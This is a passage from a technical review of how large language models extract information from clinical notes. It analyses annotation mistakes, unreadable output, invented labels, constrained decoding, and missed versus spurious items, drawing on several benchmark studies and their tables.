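| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.801 | 0.548 | 0.750 | 0.427 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.735 | 0.541 | 0.677 | 0.559 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.661 | 0.446 | 0.581 | 0.313 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.459 | 0.385 | 0.363 | 0.350 |

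Dalmia and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 beat the classifier by 23% at finding actionable sentences, but they compare two different averages. GPT-5.2's score of 0.895 is the mean F1 for actionable and non-actionable sentences, while the classifier's 0.668 is its mean over the seven categories. On the same measure, the classifier scores higher, at 0.866 against 0.813.

They also read through the errors and describe three patterns, one of which involves the header rule. The models labeled the sentence "STOPPED: Lasix, please stop taking this medication" as both patient instruction and medication. Under a discharge-instructions header, the reference often has only the patient-instruction label, so the medication label counts as a false positive even though it is right. A sentence can have several labels, so an annotator could have added the medication label by hand but apparently did not. The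 mismatch therefore probably comes from both the header rule and an oversight.

The medication labels also seem inconsistent. In one note's discharge list, the annotators labelled two antibiotics, levofloxacin and Flagyl, but not aspirin, enalapril or oxycodone. The rules that Mullenbach and colleagues published explain most of this, because they count a new drug with an end date as a follow-up action but not a simple addition to the medication list. The rules do not explain why the annotators also labelled a sentence about antibiotics that the patient had received in hospital, but not a similar sentence, "He was continued on an aspirin and an ACE". Neither sentence describes an action to take after discharge, so the label on the antibiotics sentence looks like a mistake.

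The remaining pattern consists mostly of real misses. The models received the notes in batches of 15 sentences, which sometimes separated the header "Discharge Medications" from the list below it. The models also overlooked actions that past-tense sentences only implied. In one such sentence, doctors had started the patient on warfarin, with a target range for INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots. The patient needs continued blood tests after discharge, but the models often filtered the sentence out as history.

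The Lasix and warfarin examples show the difference between breaking an annotation convention and making a clinical error. The extra label on the Lasix sentence departs from the reference but is true. A doctor who doesn't know that a patient on warfarin needs monitoring could miss a dangerous bleeding risk. F1 doesn't distinguish between the two, so an auditor has to check separately whether the output follows the guidelines and whether it would mislead someone about the patient. An output can also follow the guidelines and still mislead, for example if the guidelines exclude something a doctor needs to know.

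Departures from convention still matter when combining a model's output with human labels, because the counts would not be comparable. Dalmia and colleagues suggest that their scores underestimate the models' clinical reasoning. That may be true, but they give examples of each pattern without counts, so the size of any underestimate is hard to judge.

People have trouble with unstated conventions too. In *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, which used journal articles rather than patient notes, the researchers corrected about a third of the "data sharing" labels they audited. They attributed the errors to disagreement over the definition rather than to oversight.

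### Contradictory reports and misread scans

In *A software pipeline for medical information extraction with large language models*, Wiest, Wolf and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 70B to extract information from 100 pathology reports of patients with colorectal cancer. The fields included the T, N and M stages, which describe the tumour itself, its spread to lymph nodes and its spread to other organs. The team read the errors report by report, corrected mistaken reference values and recalculated accuracy. They then repeated the extraction with a different program to convert the scanned reports to text.

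| Field | Original accuracy | Reference corrected | New text recognition as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fields | 87% | 88% | 89% |
| T stage | 89% | 90% | 90% |
| N stage | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| M stage | 82% | 82% | 88% |
| Lymph nodes examined | 87% | 87% | 88% |
| Positive lymph nodes | 90% | 90% | 91% |
| Tumour-free margin | 86% | 91% | 91% |
| Lymphatic invasion | 86% | 87% | 88% |

Correcting the reference labels made little difference except for the resection margin (the edge of the tissue that the surgeon removed), where accuracy rose by five points to 91%. Part of that gain may come from changes to the output categories, which the team made at the same time. Despite this accuracy, the false positive rate was still 89%, so the model reported a tumour-free margin in most of the reports where the reference did not.

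Some reports had no single right answer. One described the resection margin as negative but placed the carcinoma less than 1 mm from it, which doctors often count as positive. Another gave both M0 (no distant metastasis) and Mx (not known), and the model returned M0. The score then depends on which statement the annotator chose. A prompt that requires a single value hides the conflict. It would be better to let the model return "conflicting" with both passages, so that a person can decide.

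Text-recognition failures are a separate problem because they can cause an error even when the reference is right and the model copies its input faithfully. Wiest and colleagues traced four errors to the text-recognition program, which had turned "N1" into "N:", "MA" into "M1" and the Roman numerals "I/IV" into "1/9". A prompt cannot reliably recover a number that is no longer in the text. The new program raised accuracy on the M stage by six points, more than the four known failures could account for, so it may have fixed other misreadings.

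### Teaching a convention or copying a mistake

A model can learn a written labeling convention from a prompt. For CLIP, the prompt could include the header rule and the rule about drugs with an end date, as long as each batch of sentences also came with its header. The definition of a medication follow-up that Dalmia and colleagues list covers instructions to "start, stop, change, hold, or adjust medications". Read literally, it includes newly started long-term drugs, which CLIP mostly leaves out. This difference may explain some of the low medication scores.

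The same method can teach a model to repeat the annotators' mistakes. Suppose annotators often overlooked symptoms in long lists. A developer who sees many extracted symptoms counted as spurious might tell the model to extract only the main ones. Precision and F1 would rise, but real symptoms would disappear from the database. Random mistakes are less of a danger because no rule in a prompt can reproduce them. Systematic omissions look just like an annotation convention, so before adding a rule, the developer should check that the guidelines or the annotators support it, and correct the labels if they don't.

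In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) measured the harm from faulty labels in training, though not in prompting. They audited MedCalc-Bench, in which models calculate medical scores from patient narratives. GPT-4 had extracted the values used for the reference answers, and at least 27% of the test answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate. The team trained two copies of Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, one on the original answers and one on answers recalculated with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 50 cases that physicians had worked out, the first copy scored 38.4% and the second 51.9%.

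Both copies had started at 28%, so training on the faulty labels also helped, though less. The 50 cases were also among those on which the two sets of answers differed most. The gap between the copies was 8.7 points on 887 test cases, scored against the recalculated answers. Tuning a prompt to the same answers would probably have a smaller effect, because a prompt can capture far less information from the labels than training can.

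### Why adjudicators should be blinded

A reviewer who sees the model's answer while correcting the reference may be inclined to accept that answer. The students in the distillation study compared the model's labels with the reference directly, and Vedula and colleagues describe no blinding. The shares of 63% to 82% in the model's favour may therefore be too high.

The physicians who worked with Ye and colleagues calculated most of their answers from the patient narrative without seeing either existing label. Their answers matched the recalculated label in 37 of the 50 cases and the original label in 10. The recalculated label did not match the physician's answer in 13 cases, so a team that accepted every recalculated label would have replaced some wrong labels with other wrong labels. The study did not measure the effect of the blinding.

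Reviewers who have to judge existing answers can at least do so without knowing who produced them. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports a blind review of this kind on non-clinical text, in which 49.5% of the models' spans were judged correct, compared with only 45.3% of the human spans.

Blinding reviewers does not remove the bias that comes from choosing which cases they review. If a team reviews only the cases where the model and the reference disagree, each one either remains an error or becomes a correct answer, so the model's score can rise but not fall. This is another reason to check some of the cases where they agree. The choice of cases matters even more when a team compares two prompts, because correcting the reference only where the new prompt disagreed with it gives that prompt an unfair advantage. The reviewers therefore need to see the cases where either prompt disagreed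 with the reference.

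## Unreadable output and labels outside the permitted list

Before anyone can compare a model's output with the reference labels, a program has to read it. The program looks for the structured part of the response, which may sit between sentences of explanation, and a parser splits it into fields. The program then checks the field names and values against the schema and writes a row to the table. The invented note could produce a failure at any of these steps:

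| Response | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| No answer, or "Please provide the note" | The program finds nothing to parse. |
| "chest pain", "chest pain", "chest pain" and so on, up to the output limit | The list never closes, so there is no complete object. |
| `{"drug": "metformin", "dose": 500 mg}` | The parser rejects the dose, which needs quotation marks. |
| `{"drug": "metformin"}` | The dose field is missing. |
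| `{"text": "metformin", "type": "medication"}` | The type is a synonym of the permitted label "treatment". |
| `{"text": "breast cancer", "type": "family history"}` | The model has invented a type. |

A script can detect unreadable output and labels outside the permitted list without reference labels, so these errors are the easiest to find. Whether they are easy to fix depends on the type of error.

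### Broken syntax and endless lists

*Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago, 2025) measured how often a standard parser could read the output of seven open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models were given 105 notes from an intensive care database and wrote their output in a common data format (JSON, XML or YAML).

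The team used two types of prompt. The open prompt asked for all the data in the note and left the model to make up the field names. The targeted prompt asked for one category (medications, symptoms or demographics) and told the model to return an empty object if the note had none. Averaged over the seven models, the share of readable outputs was as follows:

| Format | Open prompt | Targeted prompt |
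|---|---|---|
| JSON | 84.5% | 97.7% |
| XML | 48.6% | 93.2% |
| YAML | 39.3% | 87.5% |

Most of the unreadable outputs were malformed. In JSON, the models often left out the quotation marks around values such as a blood pressure of 128/68 or a dose of 300mg. In XML, they used tag names that began with a digit. Some of the YAML failures came from asterisks in the placeholders that replace names in de-identified notes, because asterisks have a special meaning in YAML. A hospital working with its own notes wouldn't have that problem.

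The other failures were extraction failures, in which the program could not find a complete object. There were 31 in JSON, 78 in XML and 112 in YAML, and all but three were endless repetitions of text such as "Hepatic dysfunction". They made up 19.0% of failures in the models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, 21.0% in the 8 billion models and 2.4% in the 14 billion models. The largest models also failed least often overall: 90.3% of their outputs were readable, compared with 82.6% and 80.9% for the two smaller groups.

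About 43% of outputs failed under the open prompts and about 7% under the targeted prompts. Malformed output fell from about 42% of all outputs to 4%, so asking for less removed most of the syntax errors. Extraction failures rose from roughly 1% of all outputs to 3%, and endless lists became somewhat more common. The share of failures that were extraction failures rose from 2.4% to 45.5%, largely because there were far fewer failures overall. Neveditsin and colleagues did not check whether the readable outputs were correct.

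### Examples and extra rules can backfire

Worked examples show a model the required format, and they helped older models a great deal. In *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) checked the outputs of LLaMA 2 13B, a 2023 model, on biomedical literature. They classed an output as missing if it contained no answer, inconsistent if the answer was in the wrong format, and hallucinated if it did not address the request. When the model was given no example and had to label abstracts with topics from a list of ten, 102 outputs (32%) were hallucinated and 69 (22%) were inconsistent. One hallucinated output was a request for the list of topics. With a single example, no outputs were hallucinated and 23 were inconsistent. GPT-4 had no such failures on this task even without an example.

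More examples can have the opposite effect. Ye and Mitchell (2026), in *Where do LLMs currently stand on biomedical NER*, asked five models to copy out biomedical abstracts and insert markers around each item. An output was invalid if, for example, the JSON was broken, there were no markers, or the model listed the items at the end instead of marking them in the text. On MedMentions, a dataset with 21 entity types, the share of invalid outputs changed with the number of examples:

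| Model | 1 example | 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 5.0% | 14.1% | 21.0% | 47.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.9% | 8.2% | 12.2% | 23.7% |
| Phi-4 14B | 8.0% | 7.6% | 9.3% | did not fit |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Prompt length is probably part of the reason, since each example is a whole annotated abstract. But the task matters too. On synthetic discharge summaries with only three entity types, Gemma-3's rate fell from 4.0% with one example to 2.5% with ten.

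Ye and Mitchell excluded invalid outputs from their F1 scores, which hides much of the performance lost to them. Gemma-3's reported F1 on MedMentions was 0.336 with one example in the prompt and 0.329 with ten. If every invalid output counted as an abstract with no items extracted, and those abstracts were otherwise typical, the scores would be about 0.33 and 0.20. Anyone comparing prompts should count unreadable outputs as missed items, or at least report their number next to the F1.

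Stricter instructions did not help. When Llama 3.1 8B was told not to rewrite or summarise the text, to preserve typos and line breaks, and to change nothing except the markers, the number of valid outputs fell from 33 to 23 in a test with ten examples and 40 abstracts. A larger model was more effective. On a dataset of disease names, with ten examples, 9% of outputs from Gemma-3 12B were invalid, but none from the 27B version were. F1 was 0.65 for both, so the larger model followed the format better but was not noticeably better at finding diseases.

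### Repairing and retrying

A program can often repair malformed output by adding a missing bracket or keeping the complete items from a list that was cut off. In a study of Japanese case reports, Han and colleagues capped output at 900 tokens and kept the complete items from lists that were cut off. Their program repaired 2,233 of 11,691 outputs from fine-tuned models, and only 9 remained unreadable. The repair could not restore the items after the cut. For the eight larger models, recall was 0.57 to 0.59 on the sentences that reached the limit and 0.91 to 0.94 on the others. Repaired rows need a flag because they look complete in the table.

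Retrying is an alternative, but repeating the same request with deterministic settings will usually produce the same failure, so the second attempt has to differ. It can allow a longer output, split the note, or include the parser's error message in the prompt. If the model is stuck in a loop and generating an endless list, a higher output limit only makes the list longer. Adding some randomness to the choice of words is more likely to end the loop.

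### Invented labels

Output that parses can still contain labels outside the permitted list. The simplest remedy is to put the list in the prompt, perhaps more than once, but models do not always follow it. Karacan, Di Eugenio and Thornton (2026), in *Bridging the Domain Divide*, asked four open-weight models to assign each line of a clinical note a section heading from a list in the prompt. The tests covered 251 hospital notes with 51 possible labels, and 100 obstetric notes with 28 labels after merging duplicates. On the hospital notes, Mistral 7B invented a label for 22.2% of lines, and the other three models did so for 3.5% to 4.3%.

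Many of the invented labels were reasonable headings, such as "substance-abuse" for lines that belonged under "social-history". Before analysing the remaining errors, the researchers had GPT-4o map each invented label to the closest permitted one. They sent it only the labels, not the patients' text, so there was no privacy risk. The results on the obstetric notes were:

| Model | Lines with an invented label | Macro F1, before and after mapping | Weighted F1, before and after mapping |
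|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 17.64% | 0.04, 0.37 | 0.52, 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.15% | 0.32, 0.54 | 0.74, 0.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 3.31% | 0.34, 0.61 | 0.83, 0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.09% | 0.58, 0.67 | 0.86, 0.86 |

The results for Llama 3.3 70B suggest that invented labels are not a major source of error, although Karacan and colleagues take the rise in macro F1 as confirmation that they are. The model invented only four labels, on 5 of 5,352 lines, and correcting five lines cannot make it much better. Each invented label enters the macro-average as an extra label with a score of zero. With 28 real labels and four invented ones, a score of 0.67 becomes 0.67 × 28/32 = 0.59, almost exactly the score before mapping. Weighted F1 hardly changed, because it weights each label by its frequency in the reference and so gives invented labels no weight.

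Mapping corrected some lines, but its success varied by model. Weighted recall, which here equals the share of lines with the right label, rose from 0.79 to 0.82 for Qwen, so most of its 177 mapped lines probably became correct. For Mistral it rose from 0.45 to 0.47, a gain equal to about one in nine of its 944 mapped lines. Mistral's unlisted labels included "neurologic" and "psychiatric", which could belong under either the physical examination or the review of symptoms. GPT-4o mapped these labels without the text of the line, so it couldn't determine which section was right. A fixed table of synonyms is safe for "medication" and "treatment", but an ambiguous label should go to a person or back to a model along with the text.

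### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding prevents most of these failures instead of repairing them. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A separate program keeps track of what the schema allows next. If the output has to be a JSON list, only an opening bracket is allowed at the start. After `"type": "`, only tokens that begin or continue "problem", "treatment" or "test" are allowed. The program sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to one. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the new probability of a token s as

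```
P_C(s) = P(s) / Z   if the schema allows s, otherwise 0
```

where Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens.

Suppose a model has marked "breast cancer" in the invented note as a problem and is about to write its status. For simplicity, each status is a single token and the schema permits only three statuses. The probabilities are made up.

| Status | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
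| family history (not permitted) | 0.50 | 0 |
| present | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| associated with someone else | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| absent | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Without the constraint, the most likely output is "family history", which is not on the list but which a program can detect and map to "associated with someone else". The constraint makes "present" the most likely output, so the table records the mother's cancer as the patient's. This output is valid, and nothing in it shows that the model would otherwise have output a different label. The constraint also doesn't restrict the contents of an ordinary text field, so a model could still add "diabetes" as a problem.

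*The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small models on non-clinical tasks, describes the same danger. Constraining the output format helped when it removed syntax errors without disrupting the model's work on the task. It did harm when it turned visible format failures into wrong answers in the correct format.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that, for the same prompt and preceding reasoning, masking never lowers the probability of the correct answer if the schema permits that answer. The example is consistent with this: the probability of the correct status doubled from 0.15 to 0.30, but so did the probability of the wrong status "present". They compare constrained output with unconstrained output that is not corrected afterward, so their proof does not show that masking works better than mapping.

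### Measured effects on accuracy

Han and colleagues ran the best direct test in clinical text. They tested nine models, without fine-tuning them, with and without a constraint that limited output to valid JSON and the 109 labels in the prompt. For seven of the nine, the constraint changed relaxed F1 by between −0.014 and +0.008. Without the constraint, Med42-70B, a medical version of Llama 3, produced 569 labels outside the list, about 15% of its items. The constraint eliminated these labels, but the model seldom chose the right ones instead, and its F1 rose only from 0.136 to 0.143.

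The other two models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the constraint blocked that reasoning too. LLM-jp-4-32B's score fell from 0.150 to zero. When the team constrained only the final answer, both models scored slightly better than with no constraint (0.172 for LLM-jp-4-32B), although they also had more room for output. Small details of the grammar also matter. In a preliminary run, the schema allowed any amount of blank space between JSON elements, and LLM-jp-4-32B filled the output with blanks up to the limit for 334 of 433 sentences.

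In most tests outside medicine, constraining the output has had little effect on accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues gave six Qwen models a letter puzzle and used the same written reasoning with and without a constraint on the final answer. The constraint raised accuracy by three to six points. They attribute most of the losses in earlier studies to differences in the prompts and formats, not to the masking. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that all 21 models it tested produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. Enforcing the schema changed value accuracy by −0.7 to +3.3 points for three commercial models working from audio sources. It did not guarantee valid output, and the pass rate rose by about ten points for two Gemini models but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4.

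Large schemas cause further problems. The structured-output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic support only part of the JSON Schema standard. *ExtractBench* (2026) reports that they rejected some schemas, and that accuracy can decline even when the provider accepts the schema. For a large, deeply nested record, it may be better to describe the schema in the prompt and check the output afterwards, or to split the record into smaller ones.

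### Leaving room for "not stated"

Constraining a model to a list of permitted values forces an error when the list has no correct value. For example, if a smoking field permits only "current", "former" and "never", the model has to output one of them even for a note that doesn't mention smoking. Adding "not stated" makes a correct answer possible. For symptoms, the prompt should also explain that "absent" applies when the patient denies a symptom, such as chest pain, and "not stated" when the note doesn't mention it.

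*Digital Registrar* (Chow, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to fill cancer registry fields from the pathology reports of a Taiwanese hospital. The system first determines the type of cancer, then applies a schema carefully designed for that type, with constrained decoding. The ten schemas have 192 fields in total. Thirty runs over 893 reports produced no parsing or schema failures, but some of the extracted values were still wrong. Accuracy averaged 92.0% over the ten cancer types, using the majority result of the thirty runs for each field.

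It is unclear how much of that accuracy comes from the constraint. Removing the software layer that handled structured decoding lowered accuracy from 84.4% to 81.5%, but this layer also built the prompts. Removing the schema from the prompt as well lowered accuracy to 18.2%. Describing the fields in the prompt therefore seems to have mattered far more than enforcing the constraint.

The remaining errors were all permitted values in readable records. Accuracy on distant metastasis was 16.4%, mainly because the reports and the reference labels differed in how they recorded no evidence of spread. The model also occasionally filled in a default when the report did not mention a test, even in fields that allowed an empty value. The problem was greater on 242 American reports, many of them older, where accuracy was 77.5%. It rose to 88.0% when Chow and colleagues excluded 13 fields that the reports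 often left out or recorded inconsistently.

Unnecessary fields in the schema caused some errors. For the breast cancer marker HER2, the schema had separate fields for a score, a percentage and a positive or negative status, although only the score or status is clinically meaningful. The model tended to fill the extra fields with invented values. Accuracy for HER2 was 77.3%, compared with 98.7% for the oestrogen and progesterone receptors, whose schemas were narrower. The team plans to remove the unnecessary fields, which is a change to the schema rather than the prompt.

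## Missed items, spurious items and confused labels

Output that parses and uses only permitted labels can still be wrong in three basic ways. The model can miss an item, mark text it should have left unmarked (a spurious item), or find the right text and give it the wrong label.

In the invented note, a model that finds chest pain and metformin but leaves out breast cancer gets an F1 of 0.80. A model that finds all three items but also marks "500 mg" as a test gets 0.86. A model that labels metformin as a test gets only 0.67, because the scoring script counts the mistake twice, as a spurious test and a missed treatment. The three mistakes call for different changes to the prompt.

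### Why fixing one error can worsen another

A model can find more items by marking text on weaker evidence, but some of the extra text will be wrong. Whether this raises F1 depends on how often the extra items are right. If a system returns S items, the reference has R, and TP of them match, then

```
F1 = 2TP / (S + R)
```

F1 equals 2TP / (S + R), where TP is the number of correct items, S is the number the system extracted and R is the number in the reference annotations. If the system extracts one more item, which is correct with probability p, its expected F1 becomes (2TP + 2p) / (S + R + 1). This is an increase whenever p is greater than F1/2. A system with an F1 of 0.5 gains from any guess that is right more than 25% of the time, while a system at 0.9 needs guesses that are right more than 45% of the time. A team that tunes a weak system for F1 alone will therefore tend to produce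 one that extracts too many items. That may be acceptable if staff check every result, but not if the results go straight into a registry.

In one experiment on nursing transcripts, Karim and Uzuner shortened the schema in GPT-5.2's prompt from 193 fields to those that seemed relevant to each transcript. Recall rose from 73.2% to 83.6%, but precision fell from 82.0% to 69.8%. The model returned about 280 more correct values and about 550 more false positives, so only about a third of the additional values were right. This was less than the 39% needed to keep F1 from falling, and F1 fell from 77.3% to 76.1%.

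Karim and Uzuner suggest that a short schema works like a checklist, leading the model to fill in fields on weak evidence, but this can't be the whole explanation. When the prompt also included worked examples from similar transcripts, the short schema had the opposite effect on GPT-5.2, lowering recall (73.5% against 82.0%) and raising precision (81.7% against 78.6%). Without examples, the short schema improved both measures for Llama 4 Scout, a smaller open-weight model.

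### Five types of error in five models

Ye and Mitchell break down these errors in the most detail. They tested four open-weight models and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on five datasets. Three consist of research abstracts: NCBI-Disease (disease names), BC5CDR (diseases and chemicals) and MedMentions (21 types of biomedical concept). The other two, which are closer to clinical work, are MTSamples (163 synthetic discharge summaries) and VAERS (91 safety reports from the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System). For each text, they included the 1, 3, 5 or 10 most similar annotated texts from the training set in the prompt as examples.

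They sorted the errors on MedMentions into five types:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | The model leaves "postoperative delirium" unmarked. |
| Invalid tag (spurious) | It marks "P2X3" as a chemical in "P2X3 receptor", where the annotators marked nothing. |
| Wrong label | It marks the drug famotidine as a disease. |
| Wrong overlap (boundary error) | It marks "interstitial fibrosis" where the reference has only "fibrosis". |
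| Multiple entities | It marks "tacrolimus and prednisolone" as one chemical. |

Ye and Mitchell published the counts, which give the following shares of each model's errors:

| Model | Missing | Spurious | Wrong label | Wrong overlap | Multiple entities | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 65% | 9% | 7% | 11% | 8% | 31,169 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 13% | 12% | 13% | 2% | 33,958 |
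| Gemma-3 12B | 53% | 17% | 12% | 14% | 3% | 31,937 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 29% | 30% | 14% | 23% | 4% | 28,497 |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 35% | 15% | 20% | 9% | 27,839 |

Llama made about a fifth more errors than GPT-4o. It marked about 23,800 spans, compared with 39,201 for the annotators and about 42,100 for GPT-4o, so most of its errors were omissions. GPT-4o's largest class of errors was spurious tags. Nobody checked whether some of these tags were items that the annotators had overlooked, so the spurious share may be too high.

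A model can only mislabel items it finds, so the share of its errors that are wrong labels can be a misleading measure of label confusion. Among the items whose span each model marked exactly, Llama gave the wrong label to 29% and GPT-4o to 17%, yet wrong labels make up a smaller share of Llama's errors (12%) than of GPT-4o's (15%). A new prompt that made Llama find more items would probably turn some missed items into mislabelled ones.

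### The same models on clinical text

Ye and Mitchell's own results on the other datasets cast doubt on their conclusion that Llama, Phi-4 and Gemma are inherently conservative. The table gives precision, recall and F1 with five examples in the prompt, and the last row shows PubMedBERT, a classifier trained on each dataset.

| Model | MedMentions | MTSamples | VAERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45, 0.24, 0.31 | 0.51, 0.54, 0.52 | 0.51, 0.49, 0.50 |
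| Phi-4 14B | 0.47, 0.23, 0.31 | 0.60, 0.61, 0.61 | 0.55, 0.48, 0.51 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.50, 0.29, 0.36 | 0.50, 0.59, 0.54 | 0.52, 0.58, 0.55 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.48, 0.52, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.65 | 0.48, 0.59, 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43, 0.45, 0.44 | 0.56, 0.65, 0.60 | 0.56, 0.62, 0.59 |
| PubMedBERT | 0.63, 0.64, 0.64 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.66, 0.74, 0.70 |

On the discharge summaries, all five models had higher recall than precision, including the three that had seemed conservative on MedMentions. The difference is probably due to the density of MedMentions, where annotators marked about 45 items per abstract in 21 categories, and a small model may well extract fewer. The discharge summaries have only three categories, which need much less explanation in the prompt. The error shares from MedMentions are therefore a poor guide to the errors these models would make on a hospital's notes.

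### Attempts to change how much a model marks

To reduce missed items, Ye and Mitchell told the conservative models to mark more. They report that this had little effect, but give no figures. Adding examples didn't solve the problem either. When they increased the number of examples on MedMentions from one to ten, Gemma's precision rose from 0.37 to 0.54, but its recall fell from 0.31 to 0.24. F1 kept rising up to ten examples only for Mistral and GPT-4o.

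The content of the examples had a clearer effect. In a separate experiment, Ye and Mitchell replaced the human labels in the examples with labels from Phi-4, Gemma, Mistral, GPT-4o or BioLinkBERT, a biomedical classifier, and varied the share of wrong labels from 10% to as much as 60%. They then gave ten such examples to GPT-4o and Mistral and tested them on 40 MedMentions abstracts. Here are Mistral's results when half of the labels in the examples were wrong:

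| Who labelled the examples | Correct | Missed | Spurious | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, which mostly misses items | 831 | 563 | 295 | 0.483 |
| Mistral itself, with more varied errors | 970 | 354 | 545 | 0.487 |

The F1 scores are almost the same, but Mistral missed about 200 more items and marked 250 fewer spurious ones when Gemma had labelled the examples. GPT-4o also missed more items with Gemma's labels, 394 compared with 198 when it had labelled the examples itself. Both models seem to have learned from the examples how much to mark.

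Only Mistral with Gemma's labels clearly showed the lower recall and higher precision that Ye and Mitchell describe. As the share of wrong labels rose from 10% to 60%, Mistral's recall fell from 0.50 to 0.40 and its precision rose from 0.47 to 0.56. For GPT-4o, the same labels changed each measure by less than 0.03. With examples labelled by Phi-4, recall fell for both models and precision did not improve. Each result comes from a single run on 40 abstracts, so small differences mean little.

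Checking the examples in a prompt for omissions matters more than checking them for wrong labels, because wrong labels usually lowered F1 by no more than about a tenth, even at the highest error rates.

Fine-tuning changed the balance between precision and recall more than prompting did. With ten examples in the prompt, Mistral's precision was 0.63 and its recall 0.74. After Ye and Mitchell fine-tuned it on the discharge summaries, its precision was 0.81 and its recall 0.82. Precision gained more, so fine-tuning removed many of the spurious items and boundary errors that remained with the ten examples.

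Another approach is to correct each type of error separately. *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2026), which did not use clinical notes, found that a general request to correct annotations notably reduced the model's recall. It replaced that request with three prompts, one each for spurious items, missed items and wrong types. The prompt for missed items tells the model to add an item only if it is confident. Separate prompts don't remove the trade-off between missed and spurious items, but they let a team set different standards of evidence for additions and deletions.

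### Missed and spurious diagnoses in patient notes

Mukherjee and colleagues compared 46 models on real patient notes and found the same trade-off. They used 180 admission notes from the US National Institutes of Health and 200 discharge notes from a Boston hospital, with 1,666 diagnoses in the reference labels. Every model received the same prompt, so differences in the results come from the models themselves.

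| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 83.8% | 34.6% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.4% | 74.6% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.6% | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 68.5% | 76.7% | 72.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 58.4% | 80.9% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 64.4% | 78.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 66.7% | 78.8% | 72.2% |

The best open-weight models matched the commercial ones on F1 but sometimes made different errors. Llama 3.3 70B found more of the diagnoses than Claude did, but it also reported more that the annotators had not marked. Among the open-weight models, larger size mainly improved precision, and newer releases tended to have higher precision and lower recall. Qwen 2.5 72B produced about 120 fewer false positives than Qwen 2 72B, but also about 170 fewer correct diagnoses.

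All of these models are from 2024 or earlier. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test whether a different prompt would change the balance, and their prompt didn't say whether to count a condition that appears only in the patient's past history. Models that answer yes more readily may count such conditions when others don't, which could account for some of the differences. Each note had only one annotator, so we don't know how often two annotators would have disagreed.

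Averages over 29 conditions also hide large differences between conditions. GPT and Claude models had an F1 of about 93% on hypertension, which 192 patients had, and about 77% on drug abuse, which only nine had. Llama models averaged 12% on drug abuse and Qwen models averaged 18%, though these averages include some very small models.

*A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction* (Martin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared open-weight models with a chart review of 10,659 adults admitted to a hospital in Calgary. Llama 3.2 3B had a mean recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.40. Phi-4 was more balanced, with a recall of 0.81 and a precision of 0.77. Llama 3 70B had a recall of 0.96 and a precision of 0.70, so it missed very little in Calgary, but it missed about a third of the diagnoses in the study by Mukherjee and colleagues. The two studies average their results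 differently and used different notes and reference labels, but a gap in recall of almost 30 points suggests that whether a model misses items or over-reports them depends heavily on the task, so a team has to measure this on its own notes.

### Labels that overlap

Models confuse labels most easily when the categories overlap. The VAERS dataset divides medical problems after vaccination into nervous adverse events and other adverse events. Hu and colleagues' prompt defines the first group by examples such as dizziness and ataxia, and the second as other kinds of problems, including musculoskeletal disorders. In one of the prompt's examples, a patient reports that "my right leg gave out", and the reference label is nervous adverse event. The same words could describe a knee injury, so the label makes sense only to a reader who knows that the dataset is about Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which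 the immune system attacks the nerves.

Hu and colleagues reviewed a small sample of errors. On the discharge summaries, GPT-4's errors were mostly wrong span boundaries. On VAERS, it also chose wrong entity types. The annotators agreed less on VAERS too, with an F1 between them of 0.77, compared with 0.86 on the discharge summaries. They disagreed this often even with the full guidelines, so a better prompt can remove only part of the confusion.

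Models sometimes confuse two labels because both are true. For example, "a blood sugar level of 40" is both a test result and a sign of illness. GPT models often labelled it as a medical problem, although the dataset classed it as a test. Hu and colleagues added a rule to the prompt that vital signs count as tests even when abnormal. A rule like this is easy to follow because it sets the label by convention. It's much harder to write one for the patient's leg, since the right label depends on the cause.

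Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on mostly non-medical text and found that the models still tended to choose wrong entity types. They attribute this to a mismatch between the models' broad knowledge and each dataset's detailed guidelines. A model that knows many meanings of a word can choose a reasonable one that the guidelines exclude.

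### "None of the above"

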